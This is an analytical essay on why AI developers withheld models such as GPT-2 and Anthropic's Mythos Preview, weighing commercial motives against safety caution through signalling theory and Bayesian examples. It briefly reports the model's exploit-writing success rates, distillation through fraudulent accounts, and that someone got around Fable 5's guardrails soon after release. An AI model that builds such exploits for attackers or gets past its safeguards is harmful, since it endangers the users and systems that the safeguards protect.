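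The critics were right that OpenAI withheld GPT-4's methods mainly for competitive reasons, as its own chief scientist said. They were wrong if they meant that OpenAI hid this motive, because it named competition before safety in the same sentence. It is still fair to complain that naming safety as well made an ordinary business decision look more principled. OpenAI promised to give more details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness, but it would choose those outsiders itself.

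### Three business explanations for Mythos Preview

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and GPT-4 private but sold access to both models. Anthropic went further in April 2026 by refusing to sell most people access to Mythos Preview. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* called it the first major language model since GPT-2 whose general release was delayed over fears that it would disrupt society. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, that it had decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities.

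Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, accepted that the security worries were genuine but thought Anthropic also had commercial reasons for withholding the model. One summary of his *Anthropic’s New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment* (2026) lists three: Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model widely, wanted to stop Chinese developers from copying it, and preferred contracts with large companies.

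The best evidence for a shortage of computing power comes from Anthropic. In March a misconfigured publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 of its unpublished files, including drafts of the Mythos announcement. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes drafts in which Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promised to make it much more efficient "before any general release". The drafts also included a security reason for the limited release. Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to start with organisations that could use the model to strengthen their own software before a wave of AI-driven attacks arrived. Given the expense, Anthropic would probably not have released the model to everyone straight away even if it had thought it perfectly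 safe in March.

In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, Thompson argued that when a company uses computing power, what matters is the other uses it gives up. Anthropic's existing customers were already complaining that its service had got worse, and chips running Mythos Preview could not be used to serve them.

The White House objected over computing power and security when Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120 organisations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the White House adviser David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, and that capacity from its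 new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to arrive.

An Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), but was answering a report about 70 additional companies. Anthropic could have had enough chips for 120 organisations and far too few for the general public, so the denial does not contradict the leaked drafts. The episode also counts against the secrecy charge, because by the end of April Anthropic was asking to widen access and the government was resisting.

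A chip shortage explains why Anthropic limited access better than it explains how Anthropic chose the participants. A company short of chips can raise the price or start a waiting list. Anthropic did set a high price, five times that of its previous best model, but it also chose participants for their role in securing software and paid for much of their use of the model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, which suggests that it had found a cheaper way to serve a model of this class. But Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, said in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier, which gave it another reason to release a new product.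 Thompson tried Fable 5 and wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that he could accept that the cautious roll-out had been justified. He added that someone had apparently got around the guardrails shortly after the release.

Dario Amodei later described the delay as a sacrifice. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he said that Anthropic had Mythos-class models from February and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting until June for stronger safeguards. If the model was too expensive to serve widely in the spring, Anthropic would have lost part of that time anyway, and the sacrifice was smaller than he implied.

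The fear of copying also has some basis. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic had already accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its earlier models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Thompson argued that by restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic protected its ability to charge high prices. It is also easier to monitor a few dozen known organisations for distillation than millions of customers.

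Fable 5's design shows that Anthropic took the risk of copying seriously. Axios reported that the model passes certain requests to a weaker one, Claude Opus 4.8, including attempts at distillation and risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry. The same safeguards therefore cover a threat to Anthropic's business and threats to the public. Anthropic can defend this on safety grounds, because a copied model might keep the hacking skills without the restrictions. Copying may therefore have been one reason to wait until the safeguards were ready, but it did not stop Anthropic from selling to the public afterwards.

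The evidence that Anthropic restricted the model to win large customers is weaker. The files exposed in March included plans for an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives at an English country house, where guests would try unreleased Claude features. Nolan described the retreat as part of Anthropic's drive to sell to big companies, while Anthropic called it one of a series of such events. The files show that Anthropic was courting large companies while it prepared the Mythos launch, but they do not connect the retreat to the decision to restrict access.

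Anthropic's choice of partners is a better test of the charge, though it does not settle it. Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase are customers any AI company would want, but they also run systems attackers would most like to break into. Open-source maintainers look after software that much of the internet depends on and rarely have money to spend, so a company choosing partners for sales would have little reason to include them. Anthropic included organisations that maintain such software.

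## The defence that withholding is sincere caution

People who defend withholding rarely deny that developers have business interests, but they argue that a careful developer would have had good reason to hold these models back anyway. They make three arguments: people could use a model to do harm, a delay gives defenders time to prepare, and it is valuable to practise caution before a truly dangerous model arrives. Critics often answer only one of these arguments, and the others can still hold if that one fails.

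### Cheap text and cheap attacks

The argument from harm is older than GPT-2. In February 2017, researchers met in Oxford to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) came out of that meeting. Three of its 26 authors, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement.

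Brundage and colleagues worried largely that AI would reduce the work that fraud requires. Sending one false email to thousands of strangers is easy but rarely succeeds. A message built on details of the victim's life is much more effective, but someone skilled has to research and write it. A program that could do both would let more people attempt such fraud, and against more victims. They expected AI to have the same effect on political disinformation, and imagined personalised messages to voters in swing districts and floods of false or merely distracting material that would bury accurate news.

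They then asked whether AI researchers should "abstain from or merely delay publishing" some findings, as computer security researchers already did with unrepaired flaws. They did not settle the question, but they stressed the benefits of openness and doubted that restricting code would be enough, since well-funded attackers could steal it. Developers later adopted two of the options they listed for study. One was to keep a system on the provider's machines and let customers use it there, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The other was to share AI suited to automated hacking only with organisations that met set criteria, which is close to what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview eight years later. Clark, Amodei and their colleague Michael Page repeated the idea of selective sharing in OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), almost exactly a year before the GPT-2 announcement.

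OpenAI therefore did not make up its reasons to suit the GPT-2 launch. Brundage and colleagues had foreseen the secrecy charge in 2018. They wrote that researchers should not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness", and that anyone who adopted new limits on openness should explain why in public.

In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, Stanford student Eric Zelikman argued in detail that GPT-2 itself could do this kind of harm. He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of grass-roots support. Fake comments supporting the US communications regulator's decision to end net neutrality had been detected because their format was nearly identical. Paying people to write varied ones would have been slow and expensive, but GPT-2 could produce any number of short, varied comments on demand. Its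 tendency to contradict itself over several paragraphs would hardly show in comments that short. Zelikman thought fake news had never needed to be consistent either, because it only had to restate its headline.

The harm feared in 2026 was much more concrete. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a computer do what an attacker wants. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening for ways to take over machines remotely, and found complete, working exploits in the morning. Brundage and colleagues had predicted that attackers would no longer need such expertise themselves.

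In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, the Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model could find complex flaws, but that they were most concerned by its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those blocks into complete attacks. They called its skill at exploits one of the main reasons for restricting it. These are a developer's accounts of its own product, though an outside review by Epoch AI also found a major advance in writing exploits. The accounts are still a stronger kind of evidence than OpenAI offered in 2019, when most of the malicious uses it listed were ones its staff could imagine.

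### Time to prepare

A delay is useful only if it lasts long enough for someone to use the time. For GPT-2, that depended on how much it would cost another group to rebuild the model. Howard worked out that cost the day after the announcement.

OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor on eight graphics processors for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. Howard assumed that OpenAI's faster methods would roughly cancel out the extra passes through the data that a larger model needs, so training GPT-2 would take eighty processors for a month. Amazon rented out servers with eight processors for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten of them would cost around $50,000. Trial and error might double that to $100,000. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy a machine with eight processors for about $20,000.

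Howard concluded that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to catch up, which left some "breathing room" to discuss what to do. He compared a release without warning to a zero-day attack, in which someone exploits a software flaw before its makers have had time to fix it. He was reluctant to make such surprises normal in AI.

But the same figures were also a reason not to withhold the model. Howard most feared a foreign power trying to change the result of an election, and it could easily afford $100,000. Small organisations could not, and he thought the only practical defence was for a broad community to use the same tools to spot disinformation and push back against it. He expected that releasing the model would bring misuse sooner, while withholding it would leave fewer defences and less understanding. "Frankly, I don't know," he wrote of what OpenAI should do. Vanya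 Cohen, who rebuilt GPT-2 as a master's student at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that publication most helps attackers who can use a result but could not produce it themselves. A government with its own AI researchers gains little from a published model, while a fraudster with modest programming skills may gain a lot. A delay can therefore slow other attackers even if it does not affect governments, which answers part of this objection.

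Shevlane and Dafoe also ask what defenders can do with the time. A software company can often write a repair within weeks and send it to every user over the internet, but social vulnerabilities cannot be repaired that way. Criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people will not stop recognising one another by voice because the habit is too useful. Machine-written text can deceive people for a similar reason, since they assume that a person wrote any fluent comment. OpenAI's partners studied detection and credibility during the months of staged release, but the knowledge they gained could not repair this vulnerability. The argument from time was therefore fairly weak for GPT-2, and it suits a model that breaks into software much better.

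Anthropic used this defence when it restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. It expected abilities like the model's to spread soon, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted defenders to have them first.

The same day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model and would release it only to a small set of companies. The report supports Anthropic's claim that others were close behind. It also makes Altman's bomb shelter joke look odd, since his own company was planning a similar restriction.

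But the head start is short if rivals are close. AEI, a Washington think tank, called it temporary and warned that banks, utilities and other essential services run old software so brittle that repairing it can cause failures. A few dozen well-chosen partners could not fix all of that in a few months. Anthropic later acknowledged that millions of organisations would need to copy its partners' methods, and it began giving the tools it had built for those partners to trusted security teams on request. Helping defenders prepare also gave Anthropic a new product to sell, Claude Security, which scans code for flaws.

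The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the chosen partners, found the risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

### Practising while the stakes are low

Someone who thinks GPT-2 was harmless can still think OpenAI was right to withhold it. Zelikman expected an equivalent model to appear online within a few months whatever OpenAI did, and called GPT-2 a "good toy example". He argued that researchers should work out their expectations on "lower-consequence examples" before they face harder ones. A laboratory that considers withholding a model only after it has built something catastrophic will have no tested procedure for sharing it with outsiders, and no agreement with other laboratories about who should wait. OpenAI had similarly called its decision an experiment and hoped it would become a case study.

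The discovery that GPT-2 was harmless does not undermine this argument, which never depended on the model being dangerous. Withholding it could still be useful practice, as a fire drill is useful without a fire. A fairly harmless model may even be the best one to practise on, since wrongly releasing or wrongly withholding it would do little harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject researchers' common excuse that publishing risky work makes no difference because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons that way, every group publishes, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. By that standard, the ease of rebuilding GPT-2 was a reason to develop a shared rule through practice. The idea helped persuade Connor Leahy, a student who had planned to publish his own copy of GPT-2, to hold it back. Peter Eckersley of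 the Partnership on AI called the staged release "a useful experiment" in the same MIT Technology Review article, because the debate had exposed many subtle problems in deciding when and how to publish. He was not a neutral judge, as he had co-written the 2018 report and OpenAI was a member of his organisation.

The argument is also harder to refute than the other two because no test of GPT-2 can count against the decision to withhold it. OpenAI can call the decision prudent if the model turns out to be dangerous and practice if it turns out to be harmless. A developer could defend withholding almost any model in this way, including one it wanted to keep for commercial reasons.

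Critics can still argue that the loss to students and academics from withholding a model for practice outweighed what the field learned, or that it taught people to ignore the next warning. EFF thought the debate important but saw risks in hinting at dangers without backing them up. Even if the practice is useful, that doesn't excuse presenting it as a response to a real emergency, though OpenAI had at least called its decision an experiment.

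In 2026, Anthropic planned to refine its new safeguards on a less risky model before releasing a model like Mythos Preview. Outsiders can check this practice more easily, because they can try to get past the safeguards.

### Zhang's objection

Zelikman was replying to Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of The Gradient, whose article there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, had asked OpenAI to publish the model. Zhang thanked OpenAI for raising the question of misuse and did not accuse it of bad faith, but he thought it had reached the wrong answer.

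Zhang divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as faked video. Society has to restrict destructive technologies because knowing about nuclear weapons, for example, does not protect anyone from fallout. But a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people then knew that photographs could be altered. Today everyone knows about Photoshop, and a doctored picture seldom fools people for long. Zhang expected the same to happen with machine-written text, provided people could see it for themselves. Few people outside the field read OpenAI's research blog, but a website built on published code, such as one that showed invented human faces, could reach a huge audience. On this view, withholding GPT-2 prolonged the public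 ignorance that made it dangerous.

OpenAI partly agreed, saying in its February post that the public would need to become more skeptical of what it read online. Zelikman doubted that skepticism would be enough, and compared the advice to telling people in a flood to learn to live underwater. He argued that people mostly use pictures to back up a claim, but make the claim itself in words. If nobody could tell machine comments from human ones, websites might have to verify every user and end anonymity. Users might instead retreat into small circles of people they trusted, or write at greater length until the models caught up. Shevlane and Dafoe add that constant warnings about fakes can make people distrust true information too.

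Zhang's comparison works best for a single forgery, which a wary reader can check or ignore. It is less convincing for astroturfing, because a reader who knows that some comments are fake still does not know how many people really hold the opinion. The comparison fails for Mythos Preview, because a hospital that knows about a flaw in its software remains exposed until someone repairs it. By Zhang's reasoning, a hacking model therefore belongs with the technologies that society should restrict.

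He also made a more practical suggestion, that OpenAI commit to publishing GPT-2 by a specific date in the near future if it thought the model was unusually dangerous. This would give the public time to adjust and remove any suspicion that OpenAI planned to keep the model for good. Zelikman would have supported a fixed delay if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem within any particular period, but he did not. OpenAI did not set a date, but in August 2019 it said it planned to release the full model in a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the smaller version changed its mind.

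Unlike a fixed date, a condition of that kind lets a developer react to bad news. But the developer alone decides whether it has been met, while anyone can see whether a developer has missed a date. Other groups were going to rebuild GPT-2 within months anyway, so OpenAI would have lost little by setting a date and would have answered much of the charge of secrecy.

### Clark's second thoughts

Five years after the announcement, Clark (2024), who had helped write it, reconsidered it in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter. He recalled that when he and his colleagues looked at GPT-2, they had foreseen all the larger models that would follow. He had since co-founded Anthropic, so he still had an interest in how people remembered the episode, but he criticised his own side harshly.

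He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, though mostly with much better models that came far later, and that the effects so far had been smaller than he expected. He and his colleagues had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the technology, although few organisations in the world had that much skill and money. Misuse spread once ordinary people had simple interfaces. He and his colleagues had also missed what he considered the most disruptive use, the mass production of low-grade content to earn money online, which requires no malice.

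He thought OpenAI had done too few experiments to support its warnings. For example, it had compared machine-written news with real news but had not tested its claim about impersonation. Anthropic's 2026 counts of working exploits came much closer to his standard.

Clark also suspected that fewer groups would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it, because some of them built their versions to prove OpenAI wrong. If so, withholding the model shortened the delay it was supposed to create. Even a longer delay would have ended as training became cheaper. Clark doubled a public estimate of $50,000 to put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at $100,000. His rough figure for 2024, also doubled to be safe, was $500. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put it at around $20.

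Clark described people who had been too sure of their view of the future, and he worried that he and others were making the same mistake with newer models. He did not admit to bad faith. The part of the 2019 post he still firmly defended was its call for governments to monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

Later that month, in *Import AI 377*, Clark described a problem for any developer that announces a model and then withholds it. Microsoft had shown that its program VALL-E 2 could clone a voice from a three-second recording, but had no plans to release it. Clark expected someone else to offer the same ability soon, because demonstrating an ability can spread it more effectively than releasing the original system.

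## How a motive could be inferred from the decision to withhold

A developer could have made OpenAI's February 2019 decision to withhold its model because it wanted attention, wanted to hide its methods from rivals, or feared misuse. The decision alone is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's motive. Observers infer motives anyway, usually from what the developer gained. Psychologists and economists have studied when such inferences are sound, and their methods help identify which other facts would be informative.

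### Why a warning is also a boast

As Shevlane argued in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field, a staged release makes sense only for an ability that is both risky and not yet widely available. If anyone can download an equivalent model, withholding another copy protects nobody. To justify withholding a model, the developer must therefore say that it does something new, and researchers hear that as a claim of scientific credit. Because a new and powerful capability often earns its makers both credit and alarm, a developer can hardly warn of the risk without seeming to promote its own work.

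AI researchers were especially likely to notice the boast. Many at universities already resented industry labs for marketing their papers so well that they got more than their share of citations. Progress also tended to come in small steps across many papers, so any single model was unlikely to be a breakthrough. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the previous best score on a test of predicting Wikipedia text by 0.8.

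The need for novelty also affected which dangers OpenAI mentioned. Language models can sort and search text, which makes them useful for surveillance, but GPT-2 was at most slightly better at this than models that others had already published, such as Google's BERT. Withholding it would therefore have done little to prevent surveillance. OpenAI warned instead about fluent writing, where GPT-2 was clearly ahead. This danger was also the selling point, so a critic might suspect an advertisement, but an honest developer would have chosen the same danger for the reason Shevlane gives.

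### Whether the motive matters

The accusations that developers wanted publicity or secrecy, and the defence that they were sincerely cautious, all depend on what the developers intended. A fourth position is that intentions are irrelevant, because a claim that a model is dangerous should be judged on the evidence.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) comes close to this position. The paper is about what outsiders can learn from AI developers' statements and actions, such as publishing ethical principles or agreeing to audits. Rosenstock warns against equating the meaning of such a signal with the sender's intention, because anyone who then questions the signal appears to be accusing the sender of bad faith. A sender can also mislead people without intending to. Rosenstock instead asks, among other questions, how easily a developer could send the same signal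 without doing what it implies, which the paper calls fakeability.

A developer with a harmless model could fairly easily have published a list of possible misuses like OpenAI's in 2019. A list of software flaws is much harder to fake because maintainers can check it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, proposes ways to make more of developers' claims checkable, including outside audits, exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and payments to people who discover safety faults. An auditor with access to a withheld model could test the claim that it is dangerous without the developer releasing the weights, and the result would be equally useful whatever the developer's motive.

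Motive still matters until someone else tests the model, because the public has only the developer's word and it is reasonable to ask what the developer gains by being believed. Outsiders will be unable to check some claims for months, because publishing proof of an unrepaired software flaw would help attackers use it.

Motive also affects how much people should trust the next warning. A developer that honestly overestimated a model's danger can improve its tests, which may make its next warning more accurate. Better tests will not help if the developer knowingly exaggerated, since it may do so again whenever it would benefit.

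### A second explanation weakens the first

The psychologist Harold Kelley (1973) described the discounting principle in *The processes of causal attribution*. When people explain an event or someone's behaviour, they give less weight to one possible cause if other possible causes are also present. Pirok (1983), in *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle*, noted that numerous studies had supported the principle. For example, a patient whose surgeon recommends an operation will usually assume that it is necessary. If the patient then learns that the surgeon earns a fee for each operation, the recommendation becomes less convincing, although the fee does not show that the operation is unnecessary.

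An example with invented numbers shows how far this kind of doubt should go. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer seriously fears misuse of its model and, independently, a 50% chance that it wants to protect trade secrets. The developer withholds the model only if it has at least one of these motives, which is true in three of the four equally likely combinations. It fears misuse in two of those three, so the decision to withhold raises the probability that it seriously fears misuse from 50% to 67%.

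If the observer then finds an internal memo proving that the developer wants to protect its secrets, only two combinations remain, and the developer fears misuse in one of them. The memo cancels the evidence that the decision provided, so the probability of sincere fear falls back to its starting value of 50%, but no lower.

This applies to Anthropic's shortage of computing power in the spring of 2026. The shortage makes the restriction of Mythos Preview weaker evidence that Anthropic feared attacks on software, but it is not evidence that Anthropic had no such fear. To conclude that, a critic would have to assume that companies with strong business reasons for a decision tend to care less about safety. That may be true, but it would need separate evidence.

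### Announced and unannounced withholding

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. When someone is comparing two explanations, it takes a simple form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. If the evidence is equally likely under both explanations, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change, however striking the evidence is.

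The table gives invented probabilities for what a developer with one main motive would do next after training a possibly dangerous model.

| Main motive | Withholds and announces it | Withholds and says nothing | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Publicity | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| Secrecy | 30% | 50% | 20% |

An observer who considers caution and publicity equally likely motives starts with odds of 1 to 1. If the developer announces that it is withholding the model, the likelihood ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. The new odds are 0.8 to 1, a 44% probability of caution. If the developer withholds the model and says nothing, the ratio is 20/1 and the probability of caution rises to 95%.

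People who start with different opinions about the motive will still disagree after an announcement. A sceptic who thought there was a 10% chance that the motive was caution would lower that estimate to 8%, while an admirer who started at 90% would lower it to 88%. Lowe and OpenAI's harsher critics disagreed over GPT-2 in a similar way. Withholding the model without announcing it would have raised even the sceptic's estimate to 69%.

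But saying nothing looks much worse to someone who suspects commercial secrecy. The ratio of caution to secrecy is 20/50, so an observer who began with even odds would put the probability of caution at 29% after silence, compared with 57% after an announcement. In this example, silence weakens the publicity charge but strengthens the secrecy charge, so the developer cannot answer both by choosing whether to announce its decision.

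Nobody knows the real probabilities, but it is safe to assume that a company seeking publicity would rarely withhold a model silently. But outsiders learn about such cases only if someone reveals them later. If the company reveals a case, it gets the credit after all, and the evidence is much weaker than in the example. A leak or a court document is more informative because the company did not choose to publish it.

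Critics also infer motives from what a developer does after withholding a model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company had "tacked some guardrails on" and "once again played the media like a fiddle". He saw a precedent in GPT-2.

The model's release should barely change the odds that the motive was publicity rather than caution, because both motives make a release likely. A developer that wanted headlines would release its model once it had them, and a cautious developer would release it once it trusted its safeguards, a plan Anthropic had described in April. The quality of the safeguards is better evidence, because a developer interested only in headlines would have less reason to spend money on strong ones.

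### What a costly act can prove

Defenders often point out that withholding a model is expensive. The expense can be evidence of sincerity, but only if withholding is easier for a sincere developer than for an insincere one. The economist Michael Spence worked out this condition for job applicants in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer wants to pay able workers more but cannot tell who they are before hiring them. The employer can use education to identify them, even if it adds nothing to their ability, as long as able people find it easier to get.

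In Spence's example, a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an able worker is worth 2. Counting effort as well as money, y units of education cost a less able worker y and an able worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

A less able worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − y*. This is worse than settling for a wage of 1 if y* is more than 1. An able worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 if y* is less than 2. The requirement therefore separates the two groups only when

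1 < y* < 2

If the requirement is lower, everyone meets it, and if it is higher, nobody does, so the employer learns nothing in either case. In general, an act identifies a certain kind of person only if the reward outweighs the sacrifice for people of that kind and for nobody else. An act that requires the same sacrifice from everyone can't distinguish between them, however large the sacrifice is.

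Sincerity is hard to infer from withholding because a sincere developer and an insincere one would lose the same sales. Their costs differ only because the sincere developer cares about the harm it expects to prevent. Suppose that withholding a model loses $100 million in sales and that a sincere developer values the harm prevented at $60 million. The net cost is then $40 million for the sincere developer and $100 million for the insincere one. If a reputation for caution is worth $70 million, only the sincere developer will withhold the model. If it is worth $150 million, both will. Withholding is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity when customers, recruits and governments reward caution more.

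In Spence's model, employers also learn after hiring how good each worker is, so they can correct a mistaken belief about education. The public seldom learns for certain why a company withheld a model, so a mistaken belief about which companies are sincere can last through many announcements.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET report. They call a statement or action a costly signal when the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it breaks its word. They describe four mechanisms from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper by the political scientist Kai Quek. The table gives examples of how these mechanisms apply to withheld models.

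| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public promise | Anthropic's promise to report on Project Glasswing within 90 days |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Anthropic's $4 million for open-source security groups |
| Installment costs | Over time, as it keeps the commitment | Sales lost while a model stays closed |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may earn the money back | Safeguards that later allow the developer to sell the model |

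In one of the report's case studies, on companies that release language models, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner discussed Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product. They classed the revenue Anthropic might have lost as an installment cost and concluded that the delay had made its commitment to safety more credible. They also wrote that Anthropic's motive had been to promote industry norms, not to recover its losses through a larger market share.

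The loss of revenue alone cannot support that last conclusion. Spence's condition also depends on how much Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for caution. Altman's reaction to the report suggests that such reputations are valuable. He told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for the report, which he considered dangerous to the company. CSET itself noted that companies may think about costs differently from governments and that some signals are unintentional.

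Even a convincing signal can go out of date. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) studied how the United States could assure rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that the standard theory assumes the sender's aims stay the same, but a government's aims can change when its leaders are replaced or change their minds. An aggressive government might also behave well for years if it expected to gain enough from betraying its rivals' trust later.

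Both problems apply to companies. OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell when it announced GPT-2, and several of the people behind that decision later left, so its conduct in 2019 is poor evidence of good or bad motives in 2026. A company can also afford to give up the income from a minor model if withholding it earns a reputation that will help sell a much more valuable one.

### How audiences judge a company's good deeds

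*The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Activities* (Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz, 2006) describes three marketing experiments on how people react when a company with a bad reputation does something for the public good. The good works improved the company's image when people believed its motives were sincere, had no effect when its motives were unclear, and damaged its image when people thought it was insincere.

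How sincere a company seemed depended partly on how obviously it benefited from the cause it supported. A tobacco company that pays for cancer research, for example, has more to gain from the association than one that pays for a library. Yoon and colleagues found that an obvious benefit hurt the company, especially when people heard about the donation from the company itself. The amount the company gave, compared with what it spent advertising its giving, also mattered.

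A developer that announces it is withholding a model usually meets both of the conditions that harmed these companies. The warning is closely connected to its business, and the public hears it from the developer. This evidence suggests that many people would be suspicious of such an announcement even if it were sincere, so their suspicion reveals little about the developer. The comparison is loose, however, because readers of AI news may not react like consumers, and OpenAI did not have a generally bad reputation in 2019.

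Other experiments suggest that self-interest damages a company's image mainly when it conflicts with the company's stated motive, and that the damage is smaller when the company admits it benefits. If so, OpenAI was wise to list revenue among its reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API. Admitting a commercial motive does not show that the other stated reasons are true, but it removes one reason for calling the company a hypocrite.

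### Mixed motives and convenient beliefs

In *Building corporate associations*, Ellen, Webb and Mohr (2006) found in two studies that consumers' views of a company's good works were more complex than the choice between self-interested and sincere that researchers and managers had tended to assume. The argument about withheld models is often cruder than these views, with one side calling a warning hype and the other calling it honest.

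OpenAI had several motives for withholding GPT-2. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that it did so because the model might be misused, but also as "a symbolic thing", a deliberate break with the field's usual practice. He added that Google was working on similar technology and that OpenAI wanted to frame the discussion before others did. Critics were therefore right that OpenAI wanted publicity, but they would still have to show that it wanted publicity for its own sake or for money.

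Mixed motives also complicate the test of whether a developer would have released a model if it had thought the model safe. Suppose that in March 2026 Anthropic had too few chips to serve Mythos Preview widely and also feared what attackers would do with it, and that either reason was enough to stop a general release. Anthropic would still have waited for chips if it had thought the model safe, and for safeguards if it had had plenty of chips. The test would therefore miss the safety motive, even if it was sincere, because it detects only motives that changed the decision. Later events can separate the two reasons, for instance if the company gets enough chips and still withholds the model.

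A company may also have no single motive for outsiders to discover, because the people in it may support withholding a model for different reasons. Engineers may fear misuse while sales staff welcome the headlines, and an executive may approve the decision because it satisfies both groups.

People can also sincerely believe what suits them. A researcher who has spent years on a model would like it to be important, and a dangerous model is important, so the researcher may exaggerate the danger without lying.

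Warnings can become common because they benefit the laboratories that issue them, even if no laboratory issues them for that reason. Rosenstock borrows a model from evolutionary game theory in which rewarded behaviour spreads because those who behave that way are more likely to survive. By the same process, investors and recruits who admire concern about extreme risks would help laboratories with sincerely worried founders to grow, while others struggled. After some years, the leading laboratories would issue many warnings that were both sincere and profitable. Bender and Hanna would then be right that warnings work as marketing, although no one had planned them that way.

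A costly signal cannot reveal this kind of error, because a developer that has convinced itself of an exaggerated danger will give up sales as willingly as one whose fear is well founded. The lost sales are evidence that the developer believes its warning, but only tests of the model can show whether the warning is accurate.

### Observations that would separate the motives

Few single observations can settle what a developer's motive was, but several can add up. If four independent observations are each twice as likely under caution as under publicity, together they multiply the odds in favour of caution by 16. The most useful observations are ones that a single motive makes much more likely than the others do:

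- Publicity is more likely if the developer briefs reporters before the specialists who could measure or reduce the harm, or describes the danger in terms too vague to test. It is also more likely if the developer loses interest in the danger when the coverage ends, and releases the model without new safeguards or new evidence.
- Commercial secrecy is more likely if the developer keeps the model closed long after others have published equivalents without serious harm. Other signs are that it hides details useful to a competitor but not to a criminal, or sells access to customers while refusing it to independent safety researchers.
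- A shortage of computing power is more likely if access widens as new chips arrive, and if the developer also delays models that nobody considers dangerous.
- Caution is more likely if the developer withheld the model without seeking credit for it, or quietly warned the people at risk before telling the press. It is also more likely if the developer lets outsiders test the model and publish unwelcome results, says in advance what would change its decision and then acts accordingly, or keeps accepting losses after the public has stopped paying attention.

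## Whether the withheld models were as dangerous as claimed

If tests show that a withheld model is as dangerous as its developer claimed, the warning was not exaggerated, though the developer may still have issued it for publicity. A developer may also have made an honest mistake about a model that turns out to be harmless, so it helps to know what the developer had measured before issuing the warning.

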